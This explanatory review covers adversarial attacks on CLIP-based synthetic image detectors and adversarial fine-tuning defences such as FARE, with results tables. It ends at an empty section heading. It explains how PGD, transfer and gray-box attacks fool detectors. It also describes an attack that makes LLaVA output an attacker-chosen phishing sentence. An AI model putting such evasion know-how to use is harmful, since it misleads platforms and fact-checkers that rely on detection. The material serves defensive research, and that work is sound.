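# Defending CLIP-based synthetic image detectors against adversarial attacks: adversarial fine-tuning and its cost in clean accuracy

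## How CLIP-based detectors work and how they are attacked

A synthetic image detector is a classifier that estimates whether an image was recorded by a camera or generated by an AI model. Social networks can use detectors to screen uploads, and fact-checkers can use them to examine suspicious pictures. Since 2023, many of the most accurate detectors have had two parts. A large network, already trained for a different purpose, turns the image into a list of numbers, and a very small classifier turns those numbers into a verdict. These detectors can often recognise images from generators absent from their training data, which older detectors mostly could not do. However, anyone who can compute how the detector's score depends on each pixel can easily reverse its verdict with changes that no viewer would notice. Several research groups have tried to prevent this, usually losing some accuracy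 on ordinary images, and their results conflict.

### CLIP, and one linear layer on top

The large network is most often CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million captioned images from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder outputs a vector, called an embedding. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, between every image and every caption in the batch. It then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score high and the mismatched pairs score low. CLIP is trained without labels marking images as real or fake, but picking the right caption out of 32,768 requires a detailed description of the image, and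 that description includes traces of how the image was made.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, built the standard detector on this basis, now usually called UnivFD. They took CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a transformer that cuts the picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and froze its weights. On its output of 768 numbers they trained a single linear layer. With φ(x) for the embedding of image x, the detector's score is

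s(x) = w·φ(x) + b

where w is a vector of 768 weights and b a single offset. A sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the image is fake, so that s = 0 corresponds to 50%. Those 769 numbers are all that training for detection changes. Geometrically, w is a direction in the embedding space that leads from real towards fake, and the score measures how far along it an image lies.

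Several metrics can be used to evaluate such a score. Accuracy is the share of images that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually a probability of 0.5. The true positive rate at 5% false positives is the share of fakes caught when the threshold is set so that 5% of real photographs are wrongly flagged as fake. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

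Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested UnivFD in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*. In a revised version of the paper, its average AUROC on unattacked images was 0.914, its accuracy was 80.9%, and its true positive rate at 5% false positives was only 65.9%. At that threshold, if one upload in a hundred is synthetic, the detector would raise seven or eight false alarms for every fake it catches.

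### Why a frozen encoder copes with new generators

Before UnivFD, researchers usually trained a whole network on real and fake images. Ojha and colleagues examined a well-known example, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) that was pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and then trained in full on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). It detected 63% of fakes from another GAN, CycleGAN, but only 3% to 5% of fakes from two diffusion models and DALL-E. In the diffusion and DALL-E tests, it labeled nearly every image real, including more than 99% of the real photographs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that GANs leave a repeating pattern in an image's frequency spectrum, and that a network can do well on the training data by detecting this pattern, without learning what real photographs are like. "Real" then becomes what they call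 a sink class, which includes any image that lacks the GAN pattern.

UnivFD, trained on the same ProGAN images, averaged 81.4% accuracy over 19 test sets, compared with 65% to 70% for two versions of the ResNet. On images from diffusion models and DALL-E, it scored about 82%, compared with 53% to 58% for the ResNets.

Much of the benefit of using CLIP's encoder seems to come from keeping it frozen, which prevents it from adapting to ProGAN's particular traces. When Ojha and colleagues trained the CLIP encoder too, accuracy fell to 60.6%, below the ResNet. The pretraining data also matter, since encoders pretrained on ImageNet gave embeddings in which real and fake images hardly separated.

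What the linear layer picks up in CLIP's embedding is less settled. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) ran real photographs part of the way backwards through a diffusion model and regenerated them, producing synthetic copies with the same content. The detector's scores moved towards fake long before the content changed, and the cues were mainly in the low to middle spatial frequencies. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) found that cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished pictures had higher fake scores, which suggests that content and style matter more. Both can be true, because a linear layer will use any feature that separates its training set, and Willi and colleagues saw the cues differ strongly from one training set to another. The regeneration experiment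 is stronger evidence that non-semantic traces are enough for detection, because it holds the content fixed, while Willi and colleagues' evidence is correlational.

CLIP-based detectors also do not always generalise across generator families. Willi and colleagues report a mean average precision, another threshold-free measure of ranking, of 0.96 for CLIP-based linear detectors on a GAN-heavy benchmark, but 0.42 on the same benchmark when the detectors were trained on a different generator family. Ojha and colleagues had found 0.97 on GAN images for a detector trained only on diffusion images. Ojha and colleagues trained on 800,000 images, while Willi and colleagues had under 10,000 per diffusion dataset, and the two studies took their real photographs from different sources. It is not clear which of these differences matters.

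CLIP is no longer the strongest encoder for detecting synthetic images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that results now favour DINOv2 and DINOv3, encoders trained on images alone. Cozzolino and colleagues trained linear layers only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured an average AUROC over ten generators of 0.849 for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, 0.969 for the newer MetaCLIP 2, and 0.988 for the largest DINOv3. The linear layer may account for part of the gap. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a linear layer initialised with text embeddings of phrases for real and AI-generated images, which raised accuracy from 84.8% to 92.9% for one encoder trained with captions and from 81.4% to 98.5% for another. Most work on defences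 still uses CLIP.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, by optimisation, so that a model misclassifies it. For an image x with true label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, which training reduces, so raising it makes the classifier more wrong. The attack raises the loss by lowering s(x) for a fake image or increasing s(x) for a real one. The budget ε limits how much the image can change.

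The size of an attacker's change to an image can be measured with the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.5.

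That large number of inputs is the main reason why tiny changes suffice. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to pixel value i, that is, how fast the score changes as that value changes. For a small perturbation δ,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

If no δᵢ may exceed ε, an attacker lowers the score most by moving every value by the full ε against the sign of its gradient, which reduces the score by ε Σ|gᵢ|. Suppose the gradients average 0.01 in size. Changing one pixel value from black to full brightness would then move the score by only 0.01. But changing all 150,528 values by ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, would move it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A fake with a score of 3, which the detector rates as 95% likely to be fake, would drop to −2.9, or 5%.

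Random noise of the same size barely changes the detector's output, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. Detectors that stay accurate under noise, compression and resizing can therefore still fail under attack.

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and so does the attack that follows directly from it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

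x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

FGSM computes the gradient once and takes one full-size step, which assumes that the network behaves linearly over the whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The sum above therefore explains how a small perturbation can cause a large shift, but it does not predict the shift's exact size.

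Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made it the standard attack. In its L∞ form, step t is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. The L2 form divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and scales the perturbation down when it grows longer than ε. Many implementations begin from a random point within the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same loop started at the image itself.

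Mavali and colleagues found that, with an L2 budget of 1.0, single-step FGSM lowered UnivFD's AUROC from 0.951 to 0.507, while multi-step PGD lowered it to 0.0. PGD can fail when a model's gradients carry little information, so many evaluations also run AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Farid (2020) applied these methods to detectors of generated images in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. Gandhi and Jain had published attacks on deepfake detectors shortly before, but most later work builds on Carlini and Farid. Their main target was the ProGAN-trained ResNet-50 whose blind spot Ojha and colleagues later described.

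The first attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute gradients. Changing only the lowest bit of pixel values in fake images reduced the AUROC from above 0.95 to 0.0005. Altering 1% of the pixels was enough to get half of the fakes classified as real. The reverse attack, making real photographs look fake, required altering just under 7%. An ImageNet classifier with the same architecture needed a distortion more than 16 times as large to fall to chance level. Detection seems to be unusually fragile, perhaps because the evidence it relies on is so faint.

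A black-box attacker, who lacks the target model's weights, can build an adversarial image against a substitute model in the hope that it also fools the target. This is called a transfer attack. Carlini and Farid trained a smaller and clearly worse detector, with an AUROC of 0.85, and images made against it lowered the target's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.22. Transfer is much less reliable between a convolutional network and a CLIP-based detector.

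In a query-based attack, the attacker submits slightly altered copies of an image to the target detector and estimates the gradient from the changes in its output. Mavali and colleagues allowed 500 queries per image and lowered UnivFD's average AUROC from 0.914 to 0.662. The attack was weak compared with white-box PGD, but it required no knowledge of the model.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use, and attacks of the other types can also be adaptive. Carlini and Farid adopted the rule from security engineering that a defence is only of interest if it holds against someone who knows it is there. They also pointed out that nearly all defences proposed for ordinary image classifiers had proved ineffective, leaving accuracy at 0% even for small distortions. If a defence filters the input or corrects the output, an adaptive attacker includes that step when computing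 the gradient. Robust accuracy under an attack that ignores the defence is therefore at best an upper limit on robust accuracy under an adaptive attack.

### An undefended detector under white-box attack

Freezing the encoder gives no protection here. The score depends on the pixels only through φ(x), the encoder is differentiable, and the attacker just computes gradients through both parts and looks for pixel changes that move the embedding along w. (A robust encoder, one whose embeddings barely move under attack, aims at exactly this step.)

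In the October 2024 version of their paper, Mavali and colleagues retrained UnivFD on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked it with L∞ PGD at very small perturbation budgets.

| Budget ε | In 8-bit steps | UnivFD's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0 | 0.951 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.854 |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.212 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.000 |

An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change smaller than 1/255, about 0.004, and the detector had failed completely at a quarter of that. Carlini and Farid found that saving the image as a PNG rounds such small changes away, so they switched to attacks that move values by whole steps. At a budget of exactly 1/255, however, Mavali and colleagues again measured an AUROC of 0.0 for UnivFD and for all three other detectors they tried. One-step FGSM left UnivFD at 0.038 with that budget and at 0.037 with one eight times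 as large, so the larger step made almost no difference.

An AUROC of 0 means that every fake scores lower than every real image, whereas a detector that had lost all its information would have an AUROC of 0.5. The attack reversed the ranking because Mavali and colleagues targeted both classes, moving fakes towards real and real photographs towards fake. If a real image starts at −3 and a fake at 3, shifting each by the 5.9 of the earlier example puts the real image at 2.9 and the fake at −2.9. The defender cannot exploit this by inverting the verdicts, because every unattacked image would then be misclassified.

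When the attacker changes only the fakes, the same reversal takes about twice the shift, because the fakes must score below real images whose scores stay fixed. Carlini and Farid attacked only fakes and still reached an AUC of 0.0005. Accuracy on a balanced test set, however, cannot fall much below 50% in this setting, because the detector's correct verdicts on the untouched real photographs do not change. An attack on both classes can drive accuracy to 0%. Comparing robust accuracies across papers therefore requires knowing which images the attacker was allowed to change.

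De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) found the same collapse in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*. They attacked four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors, and every attack tailored to the individual image succeeded on 100% of images against all eight. They called fooling a known detector "little more than a classroom exercise" because a real attacker seldom has the weights.

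That objection is weaker for detectors with a frozen encoder, because the encoder is usually a public download and only the small classifier on top is secret. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) tests a "gray-box" attacker who knows which encoder the detector uses but not the classifier. This attacker trains a substitute classifier on real and fake images, then runs PGD through the public encoder at a budget of 8/255. Against a CLIP-based detector, the attack lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.00, the same as with full white-box access. The substitute and the detector had learned from the same dataset in that test, which is the best case for the attacker, but the paper also reports high success rates with different training data. Without a substitute, an attacker who only pushed the embedding away from its starting point, not knowing which direction corresponded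 to "real", lowered the AUROC to 0.54.

A detector built on DINOv2 held up better in the same experiments, falling from 0.83 to 0.32 under white-box PGD and to 0.49 under the gray-box attack, though a detector at 0.32 still ranks images worse than chance. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it a smoother loss surface, with fewer sharp gradients for PGD to exploit, but a 14-step PGD attack is weak evidence for this explanation.

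Carlini and Farid ended their paper by suggesting two defences worth trying on detectors, randomized smoothing and adversarial training. Randomized smoothing adds strong Gaussian noise to every pixel so that no small perturbation can decide the outcome. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from new adversarial examples generated throughout training. They were not hopeful about adversarial training, because it had brought only limited robustness on ordinary image classification and they considered telling real images from synthetic ones a harder problem.

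## Replacing CLIP with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder

The adversarial training that Carlini and Farid proposed requires labelled real and fake images, and developers have to repeat it for every new detector. Replacing only the encoder takes less work. If the new encoder's embeddings hardly change under attack, the whole detector should be harder to fool. Such encoders already exist because many AI models that answer questions about images also use CLIP and have the same weakness. Mavali and colleagues put UnivFD's linear layer on top of one of them, RobustCLIP. In their first test, this detector had an AUROC of 0.865 under a white-box attack that reduced the original detector's AUROC to 0, but the attack appears to have been weak, judging by their own results.

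### How FARE trains a robust encoder

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the training method behind RobustCLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues developed it for models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, not for detectors. These models pass the output of a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model. An attacker could imperceptibly change a photograph to make LLaVA describe it with any chosen sentence, such as an invitation to visit a phishing site. Schlarmann and colleagues wanted an encoder that resisted such attacks and could replace CLIP without retraining the language model, so its embeddings had to be stable under attack and close to CLIP's original embeddings on ordinary images.

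FARE uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder. One copy, φ_org, stays frozen and provides the reference. The other, φ, starts with the same weights and learns. For each training image x, the frozen encoder computes φ_org(x). A PGD attack then looks for an altered image z, within the budget ε, whose embedding φ(z) is as far as possible from that reference. Finally, a training step adjusts the weights of φ to bring φ(z) back towards φ_org(x). The loss for one image is

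L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ without a subscript is ordinary Euclidean length. The unaltered image x is itself one of the permitted z, so a small loss also keeps φ(x) close to φ_org(x). A single term thus covers both of the aims.

FARE doesn't need labels for what an image shows or whether it is real. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet only because an earlier method had used it. They trained for two epochs, with ten PGD steps of size 1/255 per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They released two versions of ViT-L/14, the encoder UnivFD uses, trained with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

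In LLaVA, the new encoders almost always stopped the attack they were designed against, which tries to make the model output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. At 4/255, this attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, in 2% of attempts with the encoder trained at 2/255, and in none with the encoder trained at 4/255. The new encoders gave only partial protection against attacks that aim to make the model's answers worse, which is easier than forcing an exact sentence. Under these attacks, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 65.0 to 26.3 with the more robust encoder and from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original.

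Those figures also show worse performance on ordinary images, and the drop is clearer in zero-shot classification, where the model picks the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. Across 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning, the original CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy, the encoder trained at 2/255 averaged 67.0%, and the one trained at 4/255 averaged 61.1%. Under attack at 4/255, their averages were 0.0%, 20.5% and 32.4%, respectively.

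The loss in clean accuracy varied widely across datasets. On STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, the encoder trained at 4/255 scored 96.0%, compared with 99.3% for CLIP. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.1% on a set of flower species, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. Satellite images look little like the photographs in ImageNet, and flower species often differ in small details, so accuracy may fall most on unfamiliar images and on tasks that require fine detail. If so, detection may also suffer, because it relies on fine detail in images from generators that were not in the training data.

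### Fine-tuning with text labels instead

Mao and colleagues published the earlier method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It uses ImageNet's class labels, which CLIP's text encoder turns into embeddings using a template such as "A photo of a dog". The inner attack alters the image so that its embedding moves away from the correct class's text embedding and towards the wrong ones. Training then adjusts the image encoder so that the altered image matches the correct text best.

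Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with TeCoA. It only protects distinctions between ImageNet's classes, so it can distort anything else in the embedding. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so the lengths can change arbitrarily. They measured the distortion on 500 ImageNet images, using a 100-step attack at 4/255. The table gives the mean squared distance from the original CLIP's embedding of the unattacked image.

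| Encoder | Unattacked image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but they differ greatly from CLIP's even on clean images. This matters for a detector because ImageNet classes don't separate photographs from generated images, so nothing in TeCoA's loss encourages the encoder to preserve that difference. FARE is at least designed to preserve everything in the original embedding, regardless of the task.

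Later methods have mostly kept the text labels and tried to reduce the damage. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe two of them in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. PMG-AFT adds a penalty for moving attacked embeddings away from clean ones, and TGA-ZSR uses the text to guide the encoder's attention. Their own method, SAFT, changes the inner attack. They found that attacks aimed at a single template overfit to its wording. In a test on six animal classes, every attacked image matched the template less well than the original image did. But when they measured the match using richer descriptions written by a language model, only 64.8% of the attacked images matched less well than their originals, and with a method that also compared parts of the image separately, only 28.6% did. SAFT therefore attacks the average match with a set of descriptions. It improved average robust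 accuracy by at least 3.85 percentage points over earlier methods on 15 zero-shot datasets.

That result is about object classes, but it is also relevant to detectors. An encoder becomes robust to the attacks used in its training, and an attack through one sentence is narrow. FARE's inner attack uses no text and no particular classifier. It pushes the embedding as far as it can in any direction, so in principle it covers a direction that separates real images from fake ones. Because the loss needs only an image encoder, the same procedure could be applied to DINOv2 or another encoder trained without captions.

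### Why a stable embedding gives a stable score

UnivFD's score is s(x) = w·φ(x) + b. When an attacker replaces x with x′, the offset b cancels and the change in the score is

s(x′) − s(x) = w·(φ(x′) − φ(x))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

The score can therefore change by at most ‖w‖ times the shift in the embedding. This bound holds for every linear layer, including those not considered when the encoder was fine-tuned, so a general-purpose robust encoder can protect a detector whose own training includes no attacks.

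The bound does not mean that a small shift is enough. A verdict is safe when the attacker's largest possible change is smaller than the score's distance from zero, that is, when

|s(x)| / ‖w‖ > largest possible ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

The left side is the distance from the image's embedding to the boundary between real and fake. If fine-tuning halves the shift but also halves the distance between real and fake images, the detector is no more robust. Rescaling w does not help either, since it changes the score and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor.

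The square roots of the distances in the table show roughly how far an attack moves the embedding. An attack at 4/255 moves the original CLIP's embedding by about 30 units. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the attacked embedding is about 9 units from the reference, but the unattacked embedding is already about 7 units from it. The attack may have moved the embedding by as little as 2 units, if both lie in the same direction from the reference, or as much as 16, if they lie in opposite directions. These measurements therefore show only that the shift falls by at least about half.

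The bound is reached only if the embedding moves exactly along w, and a shift in a random direction of a 768-dimensional space would have only about 1/28 of its length along w. An attacker with the detector's weights tries to move the embedding along w, which is why knowing w made such a difference in the experiments by Musso and colleagues. FARE trains against an attacker who does not know w, so it limits movement along w only by limiting all movement. How well this works for a detector must be tested experimentally.

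### What the fine-tuning can erase

The loss function also gives reason to expect a robust encoder to be worse at detection on unattacked images, though this is an inference and not a reported finding.

Suppose that a real photograph r and a generated image f differ by no more than ε in any pixel value, and that the original CLIP places their embeddings a distance d apart. Since f is within the perturbation budget of r, the loss for r includes the squared distance from f's new embedding, φ(f), to r's original embedding, φ_org(r). If f is also a training image, the loss for f includes the squared distance from φ(f) to φ_org(f). For this pair alone, the lowest possible total is d²/2, and the encoder reaches it only by placing φ(f) halfway between the two original embeddings. The same is true of φ(r), so at the minimum both images have the same embedding and no linear layer can distinguish them.

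If r and f differ by more than ε but no more than 2ε, an attacker cannot turn one into the other but can turn either into z, an image halfway between them. The loss now pulls φ(z) towards the midpoint and leaves φ(r) and φ(f) more freedom. A detector could still classify both unattacked images correctly. But any classifier, however it is trained, gives z the same label whether it was made from r or f, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

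RobustCLIP's training makes the first case worse because ImageNet consists of photographs. The loss penalizes placing φ(f) far from φ_org(r) but does not penalize moving it away from φ_org(f), so it pulls the fake's embedding all the way to that of the real photograph. The fake does not have to be in the training data, since the loss covers every image within ε of r.

Pairs this close are rare among ordinary images, since two unrelated pictures differ by far more than 4/255 in most pixels. The closest real examples are probably photographs and their regenerated copies, like those Cozzolino and colleagues made with a diffusion model, and even these may differ by more than ε at sharp edges. But the argument holds even if r does not exist as a file. If a generated image is a plausible photograph plus a faint generator pattern that stays below ε everywhere, the pattern will have little effect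 on the output of an encoder that is stable around plausible photographs. Stronger patterns would still affect the output, as would differences in content, composition or style.

In practice, the fine-tuning cannot erase the traces completely. An average distance of about 9 units remains under attack, so the loss is still well above zero and some traces may survive. If this reasoning is right, clean accuracy should fall further as the training budget grows, and fall most for fakes whose content looks most like real photographs.

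### The 2024 white-box test

Mavali and colleagues built two detectors, UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4, on the encoders trained at 2/255 and 4/255. They froze the encoders and trained only a new linear layer on each, without adversarial examples. They used the same training images as for their copy of UnivFD, which were Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage, a large benchmark of real and generated images.

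The October 2024 version of the paper reports a test of the detectors on Synthbuster, which pairs 1,000 uncompressed photographs from the RAISE collection with images from nine diffusion models. The test appears to have used only the images from Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4, which are close to the training data. The AUROC was as follows.

| Detector | No attack | White-box PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
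| UnivFD | 0.951 | 0.000 |
| UnivFD-R2 | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| UnivFD-R4 | 0.884 | 0.861 |

Taken at face value, this result is remarkable. UnivFD collapsed at an attack budget thirty times smaller. The new detectors' AUROC fell by 0.033 and 0.067 on unattacked images, and by only another 0.053 and 0.023 under attack.

However, one-step FGSM with the same budget did more damage than PGD, lowering the AUROC of UnivFD-R2 to 0.744, compared with 0.865 under PGD. Every image that FGSM produces is also available to PGD, so a PGD attack that works properly should do at least as much damage. The true white-box AUROC of UnivFD-R2 at 8/255 therefore cannot have been higher than 0.744, and PGD failed to find perturbations as damaging as those FGSM found in one step.

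The attack's settings may explain this. It took 40 steps of ε/30 each, so a pixel value starting from the original image can reach the edge of the budget only if at least 35 steps go the same way. Otherwise the attack leaves part of the budget unused, while FGSM always uses all of it. This would hardly matter against the original UnivFD, which fails after a tiny change, but it could matter a lot against a detector that resists small changes.

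The AUROC of 0.861 at 8/255 also looks too high given the results for the encoders alone. That budget is twice the training budget of UnivFD-R4's encoder and four times that of UnivFD-R2's. In zero-shot tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, the encoder trained at 2/255 scored 43.1% under attack at 2/255 but 20.5% at 4/255. A smaller encoder trained at 1/255 scored 38.0% at 1/255 and 2.9% at 4/255. These numbers are not directly comparable with the detector's, because accuracy over many classes falls more easily than AUROC over two. Still, it would be strange if an attack at 8/255 barely weakened the faint evidence for a fake, when the same encoder trained at 4/255 loses nearly half of its accuracy on object classes at 4/255.

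Schlarmann and colleagues had also found that the choice of attack matters a lot for these encoders. They captioned photographs using OpenFlamingo with the encoder trained at 4/255, and scored the captions by their agreement with human ones. The score was 55.6 under an attack from earlier work at 4/255, but 21.7 under their own combination of attacks with the same budget. Against the undefended LLaVA at 2/255, attacks that tried to make the model output an exact sentence succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000.

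### The revised tests of 2026

In the 2026 version of their paper, Mavali and colleagues replaced these experiments with broader ones and described the attacker as black-box. The test set had 500 images, half real, from each of three sources. The first was again Synthbuster, but with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generator. The second was Chameleon, a collection of high-resolution fakes that people had failed to tell from photographs. The third combined images from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the RAISE photographs.

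The five attacks changed both real and fake images at 8/255. They were PGD, an ensemble attack, the Diverse Input attack, a universal attack and a query-based attack. The ensemble attack averages the gradients of several substitute detectors. Diverse Input also resizes the image randomly at each step, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. The universal attack adds the same pattern to every image. These are the AUROC values averaged over the three sources.

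| Attack | UnivFD | UnivFD-R2 | UnivFD-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.723 | 0.765 |
| Ensemble | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Diverse Input | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| Universal | 0.286 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| Query-based | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.782 |

The text of the same paper gives 0.689 and 0.757 for the two robust detectors under the Diverse Input attack, but the table gives 0.605 and 0.722. The higher figures seem to be left over from an intermediate version of the paper, since averaging that version's results for the three sources gives exactly those values. The table is the better source, and it shows less robustness, particularly for UnivFD-R2.

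It is less clear which model the attacks on the robust detectors used, because Mavali and colleagues write only that these detectors faced the same attacks as in the earlier experiments. For the original UnivFD, the ensemble, Diverse Input and universal results are identical to those in an earlier table, where the perturbations came from three other detectors. The PGD attack, however, almost certainly used UnivFD's own gradients, because it lowered UnivFD to 0.001, while the most successful PGD attack from another detector had lowered it only to 0.180. It is unclear whether the PGD attacks on UnivFD-R2 and UnivFD-R4 also used each detector's own gradients or reused the images made for UnivFD.

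The results fit the second possibility better. UnivFD-R4 scores 0.765 under PGD, 0.781 under both the ensemble and universal attacks, and 0.782 under the query-based attack. With this many images, sampling error is roughly 0.01, so the last three scores are indistinguishable and the PGD score is only slightly lower. If PGD had used the detector's own gradients effectively, it should have done much more damage than the universal attack, which adds one fixed pattern to every image. The Diverse Input attack also did more damage than PGD to both robust detectors at the same budget. Either the PGD attack was not aimed at these detectors, or it was again too weak.

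If the perturbations did come from ordinary detectors, the table mainly shows that attacks on ordinary CLIP do not transfer well to RobustCLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues had found the same for captions. Images that made LLaVA almost useless with the original CLIP had practically no effect with a FARE encoder. The swap helps against an attacker who does not know about it. But RobustCLIP is publicly available, so an attacker who suspects that a detector uses it can use it to run the gray-box attack of Musso and colleagues.

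In either case, the table gives upper limits on the detectors' AUROC under white-box attack. With a budget of 8/255, a white-box attacker can reduce the average AUROC on the same images to at least as low as 0.605 for UnivFD-R2 and 0.722 for UnivFD-R4.

### The cost on ordinary images

Replacing CLIP lowered AUROC by 0.031 with the encoder trained at 2/255 (UnivFD-R2) and by 0.070 with the one trained at 4/255 (UnivFD-R4). At the usual threshold, however, UnivFD-R2 had an accuracy of 82.7% on unattacked images, compared with 80.9% for the original detector and 77.7% for UnivFD-R4. UnivFD-R2 ranks images slightly less well than the original, but the fixed threshold suits its scores better.

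At a 5% false positive rate, the original detector caught 65.9% of unattacked fakes, UnivFD-R2 caught 62.4% and UnivFD-R4 caught 54.4%. Under the Diverse Input attack, they caught 0.0%, 16.9% and 29.7%, respectively. Even UnivFD-R4, the more robust detector, therefore missed about 70% of fakes at this false positive rate, under an attack that probably was not aimed at it.

The averages also hide large differences between image sources. Mavali and colleagues list the clean results separately in the intermediate version of the paper, and the averages there match those in the 2026 version.

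| Test images | UnivFD | UnivFD-R2 | UnivFD-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.889 |
| Chameleon | 0.792 | 0.737 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4o | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.977 |

UnivFD-R4 does almost as well as the original detector on GPT-4o images, but on Chameleon it loses 0.127 and is left with a weak signal. This roughly fits the overlap argument. The GPT-4o images had no matching photographs, so the real and fake images probably differed in content and style as well as in generator traces, and large differences of that kind survive the fine-tuning. Human viewers had mistaken Chameleon's fakes for photographs, so a detector has to rely more on faint traces. However, three image sources are limited evidence, and Chameleon was also the hardest of the three for the original detector.

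A detector used by a social network must also handle compressed and resized images. Mavali and colleagues simulated two levels of degradation. Medium degradation shrinks the image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50, which they consider close to what social networks do. High degradation blurs the image, shrinks it to half its size, compresses it to quality 20 and adds noise. The AUROC values were as follows:

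| Images | UnivFD | UnivFD-R2 | UnivFD-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, no attack | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| Medium, PGD | 0.344 | 0.783 | 0.781 |
| Medium, Diverse Input | 0.060 | 0.757 | 0.772 |
| High, no attack | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| High, PGD | 0.586 | 0.741 | 0.749 |
| High, Diverse Input | 0.479 | 0.728 | 0.745 |

Medium degradation weakens the attacks more than it weakens the robust detectors. UnivFD-R2 rises from 0.605 to 0.757 under the Diverse Input attack, presumably because compression and resizing destroy part of the perturbation. With degradation, it does about as well as UnivFD-R4 under PGD and slightly better under the ensemble, universal and query-based attacks, and it loses less on unattacked images. Based on these results, the encoder trained at 2/255 would be the better choice for a platform that compresses every upload before checking it. However, an attacker who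 expected the compression could include it when optimising the perturbation. The attacks tested here did not account for degradation, apart from the random resizing in the Diverse Input attack.

Mavali and colleagues present the swap as a preliminary demonstration, not the best available defence. Later researchers ran the decisive test, a strong attack that uses the robust detector's own gradients, and got very different results.

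## Later tests of the robust encoder and why the results disagree

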